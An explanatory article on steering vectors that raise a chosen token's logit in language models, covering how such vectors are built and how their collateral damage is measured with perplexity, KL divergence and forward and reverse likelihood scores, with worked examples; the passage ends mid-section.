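# Do steering vectors that promote a chosen token damage a language model, and how can the damage be measured?

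## What is a steering vector, and what does it mean to raise a token's logit?

A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers added to a language model's internal activations while it runs, to change the text it produces. The model's weights don't change, so leaving the vector out restores the original model. Researchers have used steering vectors to control refusals and to reduce hallucination and sycophancy (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, 2026). The simplest use is to make one chosen token, called the target token, more likely. The vector can also do collateral damage by changing text where the target token doesn't belong, and at high strength the output may collapse into repetition or gibberish.

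*Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models* (2022) described using gradient descent to search for a vector that makes a particular sentence as likely as possible under a frozen model. In 2023, Turner and colleagues introduced activation addition, which computes the vector from a single pair of contrasting prompts. Rimsky and colleagues extended this in 2024 by averaging over many prompts. Their method is usually called contrastive activation addition, the name Braun (2025) uses in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*.

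### From activations to probabilities

A language model works on tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the text so far, it computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. A sampling program draws one token from these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Continuing a prompt in this way is called free generation.

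Suppose that after "She drank a cup of" a toy model has only three tokens to choose from: "tea" with a logit of 0.69, and "coffee" and "cocoa" with a logit of 0 each. The exponentials are 2, 1 and 1, so the probabilities are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. If we raise the logit of "cocoa" by 1.10, its exponential triples, and the probabilities become 1/3, 1/6 and 1/2. "Tea" and "coffee" become less likely even though their logits stay the same, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. "Tea" is still twice as likely as "coffee". A steering vector rarely promotes a token this cleanly, because it changes the internal state from which the model computes all the logits.

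That state is the residual stream, a vector at each token position that every layer of a transformer reads and adds to. In Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, it has 2,304 entries and passes through 26 layers. At the start it encodes little more than the identity of the current token. After the last layer, the model rescales it to a standard size (the final normalisation) and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which has one row per vocabulary token. A token's logit is therefore the inner product of its row with the normalised state. Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, fold the fixed parts of the normalisation into the row and call the result u_t. The logit of token t is then u_t · h / σ(h) plus a constant, where h is the final residual stream and σ(h) is its overall scale. Raising the logit of t means turning the final state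 further towards u_t.

### The update and the choices it leaves open

Steering inserts one step into this computation. At some layer, the residual stream h becomes h + αv:

h ← h + αv

Here v is the steering vector and α the steering strength. The later layers then process the altered state. The formula does not specify the layer, the token positions, the strength, or the length of v.

Whether steering has any effect can depend on the layer where the vector is added. Taimeskhanov and colleagues steer a middle layer in their main experiments, and *Steering Awareness* (2025) reports injections at about two thirds of the model's depth. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) includes a demonstration on Gemma-2-2B in which the prompts called for the answer "London" and the vector pushed towards "Paris". Steering at the middle layer had no effect, while steering at a late layer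 redirected the completions.

Papers differ just as much in the positions they steer. *Steering Awareness* adds its vectors only at the last token of the prompt, while Taimeskhanov and colleagues add the same vector at every position of the prompt. Murphy and Brostow steer from position 16 onwards in passages of 128 tokens. Each later position then also receives the accumulated effect of the earlier additions, so a strength that has a mild effect when applied at one position may have a severe effect when applied at a hundred.

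The strength of the push depends on the length of v as well as on α. *Steering Awareness* leaves its vectors at the length computed from the data. Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026), in *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, scale theirs to length one. Murphy and Brostow also start from a unit vector, but multiply it by the median length of the residual stream at that layer, so that α = 1 means a push as long as a typical activation. Only this last convention makes strengths comparable across models. For example, Taimeskhanov and colleagues list the tokens that dominate at α = 200, but that number alone doesn't show whether the push is stronger or weaker than Murphy and Brostow's at α = 1.

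### Four ways to build a vector that promotes a token

The unembedding row, the Jacobian lens and direct optimisation of the target token's probability all start from the target token. A difference of mean activations starts from two sets of prompts, usually one that shows a behaviour and one that doesn't, and any increase in particular tokens' logits is a by-product.

The simplest steering vector is the token's own unembedding row, u_t, which requires no data to find. Because the logit is an inner product, no other vector of the same length raises it more when added to the final residual stream, as long as the scale σ(h) stays roughly constant. Using u_t at an earlier layer assumes that the remaining layers pass the addition through unchanged. The logit lens, a 2020 technique that reads intermediate states by applying the unembedding matrix to them directly, makes the same assumption. According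 to Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, this assumption is reasonable in late layers but holds less well in earlier ones.

Gurnee and colleagues replace the assumption with a measurement, the Jacobian lens. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, presented it on 6 July 2026 in *A global workspace in language models*. The derivation is short. Nudge the residual stream at an intermediate layer by a small vector δ. To first order the final residual stream changes by Jδ, where the Jacobian J is the matrix of partial derivatives of the final state with respect to the earlier one. The logit of t then changes in proportion to u_t · Jδ, which equals (Jᵀu_t) · δ. The direction that raises it most is therefore

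v_t = Jᵀu_t

The Jacobian J differs from prompt to prompt, so Gurnee and colleagues average it over a thousand prompts, over the positions where the nudge is applied, and over the same and later positions, where its effect could appear. Setting J to the identity matrix gives the unembedding row.

This average counts effects on later tokens as well as on the next one, so the vector need not make the model say the word at once. When Gurnee and colleagues injected the vector for "lightning" into the user's message and asked the model which thought it had detected, the model did not say "lightning" until the point in its answer where it named the thought. The average also hides variation between prompts. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) warn in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* that an average Jacobian may not behave like any of the Jacobians that went into it, and they illustrate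 the difference in four open models. By their analysis, averaging favours directions whose effect is large, steady across token positions and consistent across contexts. Murphy and Brostow point out that v_t is still the direction of steepest expected rise, because expectation and differentiation are both linear. The two claims are compatible because this result holds on average and for small pushes, but not necessarily for any single prompt.

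Pushes used in practice are not small, so the vector needs a direct test. Murphy and Brostow tested it on 19 language models, using a push as long as a typical activation at about half depth. In 18 of the models, between 92% and 100% of the target words ranked first among the 1,500 candidates scored. In Qwen3-8B, only 52% ranked first at that depth, but 98.7% did at a later layer. The vector therefore raises its target word as the formula predicts, provided the layer suits the model. The same first-order formula also predicts which other words will rise.

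A difference of means is computed without reference to the vocabulary. Taimeskhanov and colleagues took 500 model-written responses that showed a trait such as joy and 500 that showed its opposite or were random text. They averaged the residual stream over each set and subtracted one mean from the other. The resulting vector targets a behaviour, but it also changes the logits of particular tokens. When they steered models strongly towards joy, the ten most likely next tokens included words such as "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter". For lying, the top tokens were less obviously related to the trait, and included "absurd", "thieves" and "truth".

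Billa narrows the difference-of-means method to one token by sorting prompts according to whether the correct next word is the target. The resulting vector is not guaranteed to promote the target, because its effect depends on its projection through the unembedding matrix. If the projection gives the target a high weight, the target becomes more likely, but if it points to unrelated tokens, the effect is unpredictable. Across 24 families of concepts, the correlation between the target's weight in the projection and the rise in its probability was 0.73 to 0.84, depending on the model.

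Gurnee and colleagues found that only a small part of such a vector is effective at promoting a token. They took vectors from prompts of the form "Tell me about" a concept, subtracted the average over other concepts, and split each result into a combination of 16 Jacobian-lens vectors and a remainder. The lens part accounted for a median of only 6 to 7% of the variance. They then scaled the two parts to equal size and used each to swap the word a model was about to name for another. The lens part brought the new word into the model's five most likely outputs in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder and 88% for pure Jacobian-lens vectors. The swap test does not show how else the remainder affects the text, which is a reason to suspect that two vectors with the same effect on the target could do different amounts of damage.

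Direct optimisation freezes the model and adjusts v by gradient descent. For a single target token, the objective would be the average log probability of that token over a set of prompts. The published versions here have broader targets. The 2022 work maximised the log probability of a whole sentence, and Nwadike and colleagues maximised that of a correct final answer in an arithmetic puzzle. At the final layer, leaving normalisation aside, the direction that most increases the target token's log probability is u_t minus the average of all tokens' unembedding rows, weighted by their current probabilities. Optimisation therefore pushes the most probable competing tokens down as well as the target up, whereas the unembedding row alone raises the target's logit without taking the other tokens into account.

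A vector that works on the prompts used to fit it may not work on others. Nwadike and colleagues trained a model of 3 million parameters on the puzzle, and even vectors optimised for correct answers did not consistently improve its reasoning. Training a vector to produce a behaviour can also make particular tokens more likely as a by-product. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) found that one vector trained to improve mathematical reasoning, when added near the end of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, raised the probability that the answer would begin with "To".

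### Likelihood, perplexity and divergence

The negative log-likelihood (NLL) of a token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it, measured in nats. The NLL of a text is usually averaged over its tokens. Under the unsteered toy model, "tea" has an NLL of 0.69, and "coffee" and "cocoa" have 1.39 each. If that model also writes the text, "tea" appears half the time and the average is 1.04 nats. Perplexity is the exponential of the average, here 2.83, which is the perplexity of a model choosing evenly among 2.83 tokens.

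When the steered model scores the same text, "tea" has an NLL of 1.10, "coffee" 1.79 and "cocoa" 0.69. The average, weighted by how often each word appears in the text, is 1.17 nats, or a perplexity of 3.22. The average NLL a model assigns to tokens from a given source is called a cross-entropy. Here it exceeds the unsteered model's own 1.04 by 0.13 nats. This excess is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average extra NLL from scoring samples of one distribution with another. The divergence depends on which model writes the text, and is 0.14 nats if the steered model writes and the unsteered model scores.

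The toy promotion caused no collateral damage, since "tea" and "coffee" kept their old ratio, but the divergence is still above zero. Part of any such score therefore comes from the intended effect, and only the rest is collateral damage.

### What "general quality" can mean

Claims that steering leaves a model's general quality intact may refer to how well the model predicts ordinary text. Taimeskhanov and colleagues measured this as the change in cross-entropy on a million tokens of web text. In such a test, every token comes from an existing document, so a poor prediction at one position does not change the words that follow.

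Fluency concerns the text a steered model generates on its own. An odd token in that text becomes context for the next one, so errors can build on each other. For some layers and concepts, Taimeskhanov and colleagues saw a punctuation mark become the most likely next token, which led to degenerate output.

Accuracy on unrelated tasks is a separate measure, usually tested with a benchmark such as MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions. A model answers correctly as long as it ranks the right option above the others, so its score can stay the same despite a shift in probabilities that would spoil a page of prose. Fluent text can also be wrong. Billa measures collateral damage using the KL divergence on 50 unrelated prompts, which detects any change in the predictions, including changes that make the text no worse.

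## Why does promoting one token change the rest of the output?

Softmax probabilities add up to one, so making one token more likely makes others less likely. A steering vector usually changes the probabilities more than this requires, because the residual stream has no separate entry for each token, and adding a vector in any direction changes many logits at once. The text then changes further because the model predicts each new token from the ones it has already produced.

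### A bonus on a single logit

The smallest possible intervention adds a bonus δ to the target token's logit and leaves every other logit alone. A sampling program can do this after the model has computed its scores, without any steering vector. If the target's original probability is p, the sum of the exponentials in the softmax grows by the factor

Z = 1 − p + p·e^δ

The target's new probability is p·e^δ / Z, and every other token's probability is its old value divided by Z. The ratios between the other tokens' probabilities therefore stay fixed, as they did for "tea" and "coffee" in the toy model.

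To find the cost, let the unsteered model write a text and score it with the bonus switched on. Wherever the next token is not the target, the NLL rises by log Z. Wherever it is the target, the NLL falls by δ − log Z. The target makes up a share p of the tokens, so the average rise per position, which is a KL divergence, is

log(1 − p + p·e^δ) − pδ

Take p = 0.00001, the probability of a word that turns up once in 100,000 tokens.

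| Bonus δ | Target's new probability | Share of their probability that other tokens keep | Cost in nats per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.0015 | 99.85% | 0.0014 |
| 10 | 0.18 | 82% | 0.20 |
| 15 | 0.97 | 3% | 3.5 |

With a bonus of δ = 5, the target token is about 150 times as likely as before but still rare. It takes up almost a fifth of all positions at δ = 10, half at δ = 11.5, and 97% at δ = 15. Well below δ = 11.5, the increase in loss, in nats per token, is close to the target's new probability. Well above it, each further unit of bonus adds nearly one nat per token. Even at δ = 15 the ratios among the other tokens are unchanged, but the text is useless because it repeats one token almost everywhere.

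The damage also varies from one position to the next. Where the target token already fits and has a probability of 0.01, adding 5 to its logit raises the probability to 0.60 and does 0.86 nats of damage, about 600 times as much as when the probability starts at 0.00001. A few positions where the token was already plausible can therefore account for most of the average damage.

### Why a vector cannot move only one logit

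Adding αv to the final residual stream changes the inner product behind token t's logit by α(u_t · v), where u_t is the token's unembedding row. To promote one token without changing the relative probabilities of the others, v would need the same inner product with every row except the target's, since a shift that all tokens share cancels in the softmax. No v can generally meet this condition, because the vocabulary has far more tokens than v has entries. The residual stream of Gemma-2-2B has 2,304 entries, while Murphy and Brostow counted 13,369 common English words that are single tokens in all five of the model families they studied.

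At an earlier layer the same reasoning applies with the Jacobian-lens vector v_t in place of u_t. If the push has strength α, measured in typical activation lengths r, and points along the unit vector v̂, the first-order prediction for the logit of any token t is

shift of t ≈ (α·r / σ) × (v_t · v̂)

where σ is the typical scale of the final residual stream. A token rises if its own vector points the same way as the push, falls if it points the opposite way, and moves further if its vector is long. Murphy and Brostow illustrate this with a push towards "dog", which should raise "puppy" more than "carburetor".

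Murphy and Brostow tested the prediction in the same steering runs that showed the target words ranking first, on 19 models with 410 million to 14 billion parameters. For each of the 300 words they steered towards, they measured how the log probabilities of the other candidate words changed. The raw changes share an offset, because raising one token's probability lowers all the others through the softmax. To remove it, they subtracted the average change for each steered word and the average change for each candidate. The predicted and measured shifts then had a mean Spearman correlation of 0.70, where 1 means the rank orders match perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated. When they shuffled the words, the correlation was 0.01 to 0.04.

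Side effects on other words are therefore largely systematic, and someone who knows the vectors v_t can predict many of them before generating any text. But a rank correlation of 0.70 leaves about half the variation in rank order unexplained, and it measures the order of the shifts rather than their size. Subtracting each candidate's average also removes any shift common to all 300 vectors, so the test would miss damage that they all cause. Murphy and Brostow drew their words from a list that excluded stopwords and words of three letters or fewer, so the result applies to content words and not to articles or commas.

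The side effects also depend partly on the model. Murphy and Brostow compared models that were each steered with their own vector for the same word and found that the side effects correlated at only 0.44 to 0.45, so a list of words affected in one model is a rough guide to those affected in another.

Small shifts in other tokens' logits can do more damage than the promotion itself. The damage per position is the logarithm of the average of e^shift, minus the average shift, with both averages weighted by the tokens' original probabilities. If the shifts follow a bell curve with standard deviation s, the damage is s²/2. If the other tokens' shifts have a standard deviation one tenth as large as the target's rise, they increase the damage for the target with p = 0.00001 from 0.0014 to 0.13 nats at δ = 5, and from 0.20 to 0.63 nats at δ = 10. At δ = 15 these side effects hardly matter, because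 the target already has most of the probability. Promoting a rare word with a vector is damaging because its logit must rise a long way before the word appears at all, and the shifts in other logits grow along with it.

Normalisation also brings the probabilities of different words closer together, even when the words are unrelated to the target. The final layer divides the residual stream by its overall scale, so a long steering vector shrinks the contribution of whatever the stream already contained. If a steering vector added at the final layer is as long as the original state and at right angles to it, the combined vector is 1.41 times as long, and every original logit difference falls to 71% of its former size. A word that was 55 times as likely as another is then only 17 times as likely, before counting any direct effect of the steering vector on either word.

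### How token probabilities rise and fall with strength

The first-order formula describes small pushes. Taimeskhanov and colleagues worked out the effect of pushes of any strength in a model simple enough to solve exactly. The model has no layers or normalisation. Each context has its own freely adjustable vector, and a linear map turns that vector into logits.

The training data are just as simple. The vocabulary splits into concepts of equal size that share no tokens, for example lower-case letters, capitals and Greek letters. Every context contains tokens from only one concept. Each token has a fixed probability of coming next after any context from its own concept, and a lower fixed probability after any other context. Taimeskhanov and colleagues assume that the model has learned these probabilities perfectly. They acknowledge that real contexts mix concepts and that abstract concepts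 rarely correspond to fixed sets of tokens. In defence of perfect learning, they point out that large models memorise much of their data, and they trained a small example to a loss of 1.3318 nats, against a theoretical minimum of 1.3317.

The steering vector is the mean context vector over contexts that show the concept, minus the mean over contexts that don't. Because the logits are linear in the context vector, adding α times the steering vector adds α·M to each token's logit, where M is the token's average log probability in the first set of contexts minus its average in the second. Steering therefore gives every token its own version of the single-logit bonus, multiplying its probability by e^(αM) before the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one.

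The assumptions also determine the sign of M, which is positive for tokens of the target concept and zero or negative for all others. For a token outside the target concept, M is more negative when more of the contrasting contexts belong to that token's concept. If a token is 20 times as likely after its own concept as after others, its M is 3.0 when it belongs to the target concept, −1.5 when half of the contrasting contexts share its concept, and 0 when none do. The choice of negative prompts therefore determines which unrelated tokens the vector makes less likely.

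Taimeskhanov and colleagues use this rule to derive how each token's probability changes with α. The probability rises while the token's M is above the average M of all tokens, weighted by their current probabilities, and falls once the average is higher. The average keeps rising as α increases, because steering moves probability towards tokens with high M. Most tokens' probabilities therefore rise to a single peak and then fall. The exceptions are the tokens with the highest M, whose probabilities keep rising, and those with the lowest M, whose probabilities keep falling.

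A made-up example with four possible next words shows the pattern. The vector promotes chocolate drinks, so "chocolate" and "cocoa" have positive M.

| Strength α | "tea" (M = −1) | "milk" (M = 0) | "cocoa" (M = 1) | "chocolate" (M = 2) | Cost in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.46 | 1.45 |
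| 4 | under 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.92 | 6.03 |

"Milk" becomes more likely at first, although the vector gives it no bonus, because "tea" becomes less likely. It peaks near α = 1 and then declines. "Cocoa" also peaks, a little below α = 2, even though it belongs to the target concept, and then declines as "chocolate" takes up more of the probability. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that tokens outside the target concept always peak at a lower strength than tokens within it. They infer that a range of strengths is useful because it favours the target tokens without yet collapsing the distribution onto a few of them. The peaks' positions depend on the context, so they suggest adapting the strength to the prompt.

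As steering strength increases, the target concept's total probability rises along an S-shaped curve and never falls. The probability of a concept that contains neither the highest-M nor the lowest-M tokens approaches zero at large strengths in either direction. Taimeskhanov and colleagues write in their commentary that it returns to its unsteered value, but their stated limit and its proof give zero. In 2024, Park and colleagues made the stronger assumption that concept directions are orthogonal, and predicted that the probability of other concepts would stay constant. Taimeskhanov and colleagues accept that this can hold for concepts nearly orthogonal to the vector, but not for those whose representations overlap with the target's.

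### Very large strengths

In the simplified model, increasing α without limit puts all the probability on the tokens with the highest M. A real transformer behaves differently because of normalisation. Every layer after the point of steering takes a normalised copy of the residual stream as input, so what it adds stays within a fixed bound however large α becomes. As α grows, the steering term αv becomes much larger than the prompt's contribution and everything the later layers add. The final normalisation then removes the length of the sum and keeps only its direction, which approaches that of v. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that the logits converge to those obtained by normalising v and applying the unembedding matrix.

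At that point the prompt no longer has any influence. The model gives the same probabilities after a recipe as after a line of code, and the average NLL on ordinary text levels off. It levels off at a high value because a fixed set of probabilities can never predict a text better than that text's own word frequencies, and the probabilities implied by a steering vector will usually be far worse. Strong steering therefore produces degenerate output even when the vector is well chosen. The quality of the vector affects how much useful steering is possible before the prompt's influence fades.

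### The check on real models

Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested these predictions on 11 language models, from a one-layer GPT with 9 million parameters to versions of Qwen 3, Llama 2 and Mistral with 7 or 8 billion. They steered the models towards 12 traits and topics, including joy, evil, lying and mathematics.

The rise and fall of individual tokens appeared across models and traits. The plots follow the eight tokens most likely at α = 200, in one fixed context at a time. They are good evidence that such tokens often peak and then decline, but they don't show what happens to the tens of thousands of others. The theory was also less successful at predicting which tokens would dominate. When the researchers steered the final layer, the dominant tokens were those with extreme M, as predicted, but at intermediate layers they generally were not. Steering early layers often made tokens unrelated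 to the trait dominant.

To check the S-shaped curve, they sampled 32 completions for each of 12 prompts at every strength and asked another model, Gemma 3 12B, whether the trait was present. The curves were mostly S-shaped, and the appendix describes the prediction as "more often true than false". Easy traits such as joy gave cleaner curves than lying did. Sometimes punctuation took over the output, as described earlier, and interrupted the rise. When Gemma 3 1B was steered towards evil, an early bump appeared because the judge counted words such as "cold" and "sad" as evil, and a stricter instruction removed most of it. The original instruction accepted any word linked to the trait, even in text that made no sense, so incoherent output could still score high.

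In all eleven models, the loss on the million tokens of FineWeb web text was lowest around α = 0, rose on both sides and levelled off at large strengths. MMLU accuracy also fell with stronger steering towards evil. Vectors built from 10 positive and 10 negative texts, instead of 500 of each, showed the same patterns.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues use these results to propose a procedure for choosing the steering strength. The first step is to find the strength at which the output clearly degenerates, either because it concentrates on a few tokens or because it no longer depends on the prompt. The second is to search below that strength for the one that produces most of the desired trait while keeping the rise in cross-entropy under a chosen threshold. The theory narrows the range of strengths to search, but it doesn't determine what the threshold should be.

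### Does steering necessarily make predictions worse?

For small strengths, Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that the rise in cross-entropy is

½ × α² × (average variance of M)

plus terms that become negligible as α shrinks. The variance is taken over the tokens the model considers likely in each context, and the average is over contexts. There is no term proportional to α, and a variance cannot be negative, so any small push in either direction raises the loss. In the four-word example the variance is 0.37, which puts the cost at 0.0019 nats for α = 0.1 and four times that for α = 0.2. At α = 1 the formula gives 0.19 nats where the true cost is 0.27, so it is already too optimistic. From this theorem the paper concludes that "steering necessarily degrades global performance".

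The conclusion assumes that the model is perfectly trained. A model whose probabilities match the text exactly has the lowest possible loss, so changing those probabilities can only increase it. If the match is imperfect, the derivation in the paper's appendix leaves a term proportional to α. Its coefficient is the average M under the model's probabilities minus the average M of the tokens that occur. When the text contains more of the promoted tokens than the model predicts, the coefficient is negative, so a weak push improves the predictions.

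Suppose a word occurs once in 10,000 tokens in a collection of text, but the model expects it once in 100,000. Adding about 2.3 to the word's logit corrects the error and lowers the average NLL by 0.00014 nats. The gain is small because the word is rare, but a vector that corrects a mismatch in format or style could gain more. Occasional reports of slightly lower perplexity at low steering strength are therefore consistent with the mathematics, and contradict only the claim that steering necessarily raises perplexity.

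The FineWeb results don't settle the matter either. Some of the eleven models had been tuned for chat, so we shouldn't expect their predictions to match web pages exactly. The lowest point of the curve could therefore be slightly to one side of zero, but too close to notice on a plot that covers the full range of strengths. A U-shape around zero is stronger evidence that steering soon becomes harmful than that even the smallest push is harmful.

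The assumption holds exactly only for text sampled from the unsteered model's probabilities. On such text, the expected rise in NLL is a KL divergence, which is never negative. Even then, the rise shows only that the steered model differs from the unsteered one, and that difference can be an improvement.

*Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods* (Wolf, Wies and colleagues, 2024) also derives harm that grows with the square of the steering strength, but by a different argument. It defines helpfulness as the probability of a correct answer and assumes that, on questions unrelated to the steered behaviour, steering adds random noise to the logits of the most likely answers. Because the model exponentiates logits to get probabilities, a rise in a wrong answer's logit adds more weight than an equal fall removes. The total weight of the wrong answers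 therefore grows on average, in proportion to the square of the strength. The intended behaviour changes roughly in proportion to the strength until it approaches its ceiling, so halving a weak push roughly halves the benefit and cuts the harm to a quarter.

They tested this on Llama 2 13B and its chat version, steering towards or away from harmful and racist answers. At a coefficient of 2.5 on their scale, the behaviour score changed sign, while the probability of correct answers on MMLU had fallen only moderately. Performance on HumanEval, a set of programming tasks, was also highest near zero steering strength and declined along a roughly parabolic curve.

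The theorem gives only a loose upper limit on helpfulness. With a looseness factor that Wolf and colleagues use in their illustration, the limit at zero steering strength is 0.8 for a question the unsteered model answers correctly half the time, so the theorem would permit a substantial improvement before any decline. The noise assumption also may not hold when the target is a single token. Murphy and Brostow's correlations show that shifts on other words depend on how those words relate to the target, so the shifts are not random for questions on a related subject.

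Weak pushes have an advantage under both theories, but it may be hard to use when the target token is rare. A rare token's probability can rise many times over while the token still almost never appears. If the token starts at p = 0.00001, its logit has to rise by about 7 before it appears at 1% of positions, and by then the shifts on other tokens may be too large for the small-strength formula to be accurate.

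### How one inserted token changes everything after it

All of these effects are for a single prediction, but in free generation even a small probability per position adds up. At δ = 5, the target from the first table appears with probability 0.0015 at each step. If that probability stayed constant, the word would appear at least once in about 14% of 100-token passages and about 52% of 500-token passages. It may not fit the context, even though most of the predictions in such a passage would be almost unchanged.

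The promoted word's probability doesn't stay constant, because a word that has just appeared is often more likely to appear again. Suppose that one "cocoa" raises the unsteered model's probability for the word from 0.00001 to 0.001 at each of the following positions. With the same bonus of 5, the steered probability rises from 0.0015 to 0.13. The word is then likely to return within the next dozen tokens, and each return can raise its probability further. A steering strength that looked harmless when measured at the start of a passage may therefore cause repetition later.

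The model may repeat the promoted token, or it may fit the token into the text, so that a story about a cup of tea turns into one about a chocolate factory. Every later sentence can be grammatical and likely given the text before it, even though the model would not have written any of them without the vector. The vector's side effects on other words can also redirect the text, even if the promoted token never appears. If the vector changes "She poured the milk" to "She spilled the milk", even the unsteered model would continue the two sentences differently.

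The FineWeb test doesn't measure these effects because it scores existing documents. When the steered model continues from its own output, the text's drift depends on how often the model makes an unusual choice and whether the words that follow lead back to the original subject or further from it.

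## How is the damage measured from the likelihood of freely generated text?

Scoring existing documents doesn't show how far a steered model's own text drifts, so some researchers score text that the models generate. The phrase "NLL of free generations relative to the unsteered model" can describe two measurements, because either the steered or the unsteered model could have generated the text.

The forward score is the steered model's NLL on text generated by the unsteered model, minus the unsteered model's NLL on the same text. The reverse score is the unsteered model's NLL on text generated by the steered model, minus its NLL on its own text. Steering can make the text look worse by one score but not by the other.

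### What each score estimates

Let p(x) be the probability of a text x under the unsteered model and q(x) its probability under the steered model. If x is sampled from p, the forward score is

average of [log p(x) − log q(x)] = KL(p‖q)

or KL(unsteered‖steered), where the model named first generates the text. In expectation it is never negative. The logarithm is a concave function, so the average of log(q/p) is at most the logarithm of the average of q/p. When the texts come from p, the average of q/p is the sum of q over all texts, which is 1, and log 1 is 0. A small sample can still give a slightly negative estimate by chance.

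The forward score is zero when the steering strength α is zero, and it can't go below zero, so α = 0 is its minimum. A smooth curve is flat at its minimum, so the score has no term proportional to α. For a weak push, it therefore grows with α².

This argument doesn't hold for text from an outside corpus, where steering can look beneficial if the text's subject matches the vector's. In an example from *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023), adding a vector for weddings lowered perplexity to 0.875 of its original value on wedding-related sentences and to 0.994 on unrelated ones.

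The reverse score is the difference between two averages:

average of −log p(x) over steered texts, minus average of −log p(x) over unsteered texts

The second average is the entropy of the unsteered model, H(p), which is the NLL it gives its own samples. Adding and subtracting the steered model's entropy, H(q), turns the difference into

KL(q‖p) + H(q) − H(p)

The divergence KL(q‖p) is never negative, but the change in entropy can be. Steering that makes the output more predictable lowers the entropy. If this drop is larger than the divergence, the reverse score is negative, which looks like an improvement.

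The two divergences behave alike when steering is weak. *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (2026) proves that the KL divergence between two steered next-token distributions is quadratic, to leading order, in the difference between their steering vectors. Setting one vector to zero gives KL(steered‖unsteered), so this divergence has no linear term either. The reverse score usually does have a linear term, which comes entirely from the entropy. For a single prediction, this term raises the score if the vector favours tokens that are unlikely under the unsteered model, and lowers it if the vector favours likely ones.

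### A worked example with three tokens

Suppose the unsteered model gives "tea" a probability of 0.70, "coffee" 0.29 and "cocoa" 0.01. Its entropy is 0.65 nats. The table shows the results of adding 3 to either the "cocoa" logit or the "tea" logit.

| Logit raised by 3 | New probabilities of tea, coffee, cocoa | Forward score | KL(steered‖unsteered) | Change in entropy | Reverse score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
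| "cocoa" | 0.59, 0.24, 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.33 | +0.30 | 0.63 |
| "tea" | 0.979, 0.020, 0.001 | 0.56 | 0.27 | −0.55 | −0.28 |

Promoting "tea" does about four times as much damage as promoting "cocoa" by the forward score, but by the reverse score promoting "tea" is an improvement and only promoting "cocoa" is harmful. The model steered towards "tea" generates it 98% of the time, and the unsteered model assigns such text a high probability because "tea" was already its most likely choice. The two scores also disagree when the push is weak. Adding only 0.1 to the logit of "tea" lowers the reverse score to −0.020 nats, while the forward score is 0.001.

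For rare target tokens, the reverse score is more sensitive than the forward score. If steering adds 5 to the logit of the word from the previous section, which has a probability of 0.00001, the forward score is 0.0014 nats per token. If the unsteered model's other tokens have an average NLL of 2 nats, the reverse score is about 0.014, ten times as high, because each appearance of the word has an NLL of 11.5 nats under the unsteered model.

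Repetition reduces this sensitivity. If one "cocoa" raises the unsteered model's probability of a second "cocoa" from 0.00001 to 0.001, the second word's NLL falls from 11.5 to 6.9 nats, and further repetitions may have an even lower NLL. A text that repeats a single word can therefore have a lower NLL than ordinary prose.

*Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) reports this effect. Some Gemma-3 outputs repeated words such as "contentment" and had low perplexity under an external language model, although they were degraded. In the same experiments, perplexity for Gemma-2-2B-IT at the stronger setting was 0.9 times its value at the weaker one, which the paper interprets as a possible gain in coherence. A drop in entropy could also produce this ratio, so the ratio alone isn't evidence that coherence improved.

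Scoring the steered text with the steered model as well fixes this problem. Subtracting that NLL from the unsteered model's NLL on the same text removes the entropy term and leaves KL(steered‖unsteered). The entropy change can then be reported separately. In the "tea" example, the apparent gain combines a divergence of 0.27 nats with an entropy loss of 0.55 nats.

In the forward score, as in the FineWeb test, the steered model never continues from its own output. The score therefore reflects the chance of generating a misplaced "cocoa" but not the text that would follow. The reverse score includes that text, though the text may score as ordinary.

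### Why the sampling settings matter

Both identities require the text to come from the same probabilities that the models use for scoring. This means sampling from the whole vocabulary at temperature 1. The sampling program divides the logits by the temperature, so a value below 1 favours likely tokens. Top-p sampling keeps only the most likely tokens, just enough for their total probability to reach p. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token.

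The three-token example shows how greedy decoding can make both scores misleading. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely word, which is "tea" for the unsteered model. A push towards "tea" raises that word's probability from 0.70 to 0.979, so the forward score is −0.34 nats even though the true divergence is 0.56. After a push towards "cocoa", "tea" is still the most likely word, so the steered and unsteered texts are identical and the reverse score is zero, although sampling would produce "cocoa" 17% of the time.

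If the text comes from an altered distribution r, the forward score estimates KL(r‖q) − KL(r‖p). This difference can be negative and can have a term linear in α, as with an outside corpus. To test a temperature of 0.6, a researcher can restore the identities by dividing both models' logits by 0.6 before scoring. Top-p sampling is harder to handle this way because the two models may discard different tokens. If the text contains a token that the scoring model has discarded, the token's probability is zero and its NLL is infinite.

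### Separating the intended shift from collateral damage

Part of any forward score comes from the intended effect, as the toy example in the first section showed. The chain rule for KL divergence separates this part from the rest. It treats a prediction as two choices: whether the next token is the target, and, if it isn't, which other token it is. With target probabilities p_t before steering and q_t after it, the forward divergence at one position is the sum of

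intended shift: p_t · log(p_t / q_t) + (1 − p_t) · log((1 − p_t) / (1 − q_t))

distortion: (1 − p_t) × KL between the other tokens' probabilities, each set rescaled to sum to 1

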